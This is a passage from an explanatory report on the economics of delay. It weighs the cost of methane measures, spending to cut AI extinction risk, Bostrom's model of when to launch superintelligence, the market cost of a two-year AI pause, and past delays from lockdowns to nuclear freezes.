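UNEP's full set of methane measures would cost $127 billion a year and cut emissions by 131 million tonnes, an average of about $970 a tonne. The benefit of avoiding a tonne is the social cost of methane, which is the damage that one more tonne does to people over the following decades, in today's money. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put this at about $2,400 for a tonne emitted in 2030, or $1,900 to $3,200 depending on how much weight is given to future damage. The measures would therefore be worth about two and a half times their cost, before counting deaths from ozone. The Trump administration has since told agencies to avoid such estimates unless a law requires them.

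Eos (2025) reports UNEP's estimate that meeting the Global Methane Pledge would avoid $330 billion of damage a year by 2030, or about $2,700 a tonne of methane.

The cost of individual measures varies widely around the average. According to UNEP, low-cost measures could deliver 80 per cent of the possible reduction. If these were free, cutting the remaining 26 million tonnes would cost about $4,800 a tonne, twice the damage each tonne does. That figure is an upper limit, but it means a government could sensibly adopt most of the measures and reject the most expensive ones.

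### What a smaller risk of extinction is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the value of a statistical life to AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. Spread over 20 years, the payment would still be about 6 per cent of output a year. The calculation excludes any value placed on future generations.

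How much is worth spending depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's main case has a 1 per cent risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent, the best level of spending rises to 23.2 per cent of output. If spending can eliminate only a fifth of a 1 per cent risk, it falls to 5.9 per cent.

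The best amount to spend is zero when the first dollar prevents less than a dollar's worth of expected deaths. In the main case, the first dollar prevents about $3 worth, but only 30 cents' worth if the risk is 0.1 per cent. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of output but was zero in a third of them. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of output, or more than $310 billion a year.

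Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even if the risk of extinction is only about 1 per cent, society should give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to eliminate it. They assume that AI raises economic growth to 30 per cent a year, which makes the future at stake extremely valuable.

Jones estimates the value of spending on safety, but the same calculation can be used for a delay. A year's delay that lowered the risk by 1 percentage point would be worth $100,000 to each American, while one that lowered it by 0.01 points would be worth $1,000. Nobody knows which reduction is closer to the truth.

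### Deaths while waiting

Delaying AI could also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would lengthen the average life unless the risk of it killing everyone exceeded 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

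These limits fall sharply if waiting makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's simplest model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. Suppose the launch carries a 20 per cent risk, which safety research cuts by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. It also costs about 2 per cent of people the long life they would otherwise have had (1/40 of the 80 per cent chance of success), so the gain and the loss nearly cancel. The model's rule is to launch once the risk falls to:

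cut-off = (d − e) / (d + g)

Here d is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), e is the rate after launch (1/1,400), and g is −ln(1 − the yearly fall in risk).

| Yearly fall in risk | Cut-off | Best wait at 5% initial risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
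| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The death rate of 1 in 40 overstates the deaths during a short wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. With that rate in the formula, the cut-off for research that reduces the risk by a tenth a year drops from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The correction matters less for long waits, because the people now alive would grow older and die at a higher rate.

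The best time to launch also depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the 8-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best policy changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best in both cases.

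At a risk of 1 per cent, Jones would spend a large share of national output on safety, while in Bostrom's model the best choice is to launch with almost no delay. These results are compatible because a government can pay for safety research without delaying the launch.

### The price of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, estimated in May 2026 how a pause in AI development would affect financial markets, partly out of concern for his own investments. In his scenario, an international agency strictly limits AI development in 2028 and 2029, spending on training falls by 90 per cent, and capabilities advance at a fifth of their normal speed. In his central estimate, the S&P 500 index of large US companies falls by 27.8 per cent at once, a loss of $20 trillion, and is still down 17.6 per cent a year later. AI developers lose 69 per cent of their value and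 chip companies lose 56 per cent.

The length of the pause has very little effect on this loss. In McCluskey's model, a one-year pause lowers the index by 27.5 per cent and a four-year pause by 29.6 per cent. The rules that follow the pause matter a little more. He assumes that regulators would then hold AI progress to half its unregulated speed. If they allowed three-quarters, the index would fall by 24.5 per cent. He also assumes that without a pause, investors would expect economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2040. If they expected less from AI, the index would fall less.

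The $12.7 trillion loss that remains after a year is about $37,000 per American. At $10 million per life, the pause would be worth that much if it lowered everyone's risk of death by about 0.4 percentage points. The comparison is rough because share prices leave out what customers would have gained from AI and the lives faster medical research might have saved.

Gan measures the cost of delay by the value of the services that AI customers lose. If safety research is just productive enough for a company to meet the regulator's limits after several months of it, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. In his main scenario, where research is more productive, the smallest loss to customers under this kind of policy is 4.1 per cent. More productive research therefore reduces customers' losses from a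 delay and makes the delay more useful.

### Why there is no common price

| Case | Time gained | Main cost | Who paid | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, first lockdown | Nearly five months without sustained growth | Lost output and learning | Workers, businesses, taxpayers and children | Good on infections, disputed on what the order added |
| New Zealand | About two years | Closed border and lockdowns | Residents, separated families and tourism | Good |
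| Hong Kong and mainland China | Two to three years | Long restrictions | Residents | Good for Hong Kong, poor for the mainland's death toll |
| Iran, 2015 agreement | Breakout time of about a year until 2019 | Relief from sanctions | Governments that gave up that pressure | Good for declared plants |
| Iran, strikes of 2025 | About six months by one estimate | War and lost inspection | Mainly people in Iran and Israel | Weak |
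| Iraq after Osirak | Unknown, possibly less than none | A larger secret programme | Iraq and the countries it threatened | Weak |
| North Korea, 1994 freeze | Eight years for plutonium | Fuel oil and unfinished reactors | The United States and its partners | Good for plutonium, weak for uranium |
| Nuclear alert, 1991 | Hours to days before a launch | Slower response | The two militaries | Good on the changes, none on launches prevented |
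| Methane, all measures | About five to seven years by 2050 | $127 billion a year | Energy companies, farmers and governments | Good on cost, uncertain on temperature |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Seven months to two years | Postponed experiments | Geneticists | Good |
| Bird flu research, 2012 | One year | Postponed experiments | Researchers | Good on dates, none on harm avoided |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Just over three years | Stopped projects | Funded laboratories | Good on dates, none on harm avoided |
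| US suspension, 2025 | At least a year and a half | 40 suspended projects | Funded laboratories | Good on dates, none on harm avoided |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown | Little so far | Hardly anyone | Weak |
| AI companies, 2026 | Weeks at most | Staff time, computing power and lost lead | The companies | Mostly their own statements |
| Two-year AI pause (proposed) | Up to two years | Lower share values and later benefits | Investors, customers and patients | Speculative |

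Dividing cost by months gained gives a misleading comparison. If Britain's lockdown cost £200 billion and gained five months, each month cost about £600 per resident. Twenty years of methane measures would cost $2.5 trillion and gain about seven years, so each month would cost under $4 per person worldwide. But a month without a growing epidemic saves thousands of lives in one country, while a month's delay in warming spares billions of people a very small amount of heat. The monthly cost of the methane measures also rises the longer governments keep paying, because the delay stays at about seven years as long as warming continues at the same rate.

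In some cases, we can't calculate what was given up for each month gained. If the raid on Osirak sped up Iraq's work, it gained no months. Iran's year of breakout time was time to respond to a violation, and governments never had to use it. The value of a month's delay also depends on when it comes. In Britain, delaying infections by a month gained little in the summer of 2020 but would have saved many lives in January 2021, when old people were weeks away from a vaccine. Comparing what is given up per month is useful only for choosing between two ways of delaying the same hazard at the same time, such as closing a border or reducing contacts at home.
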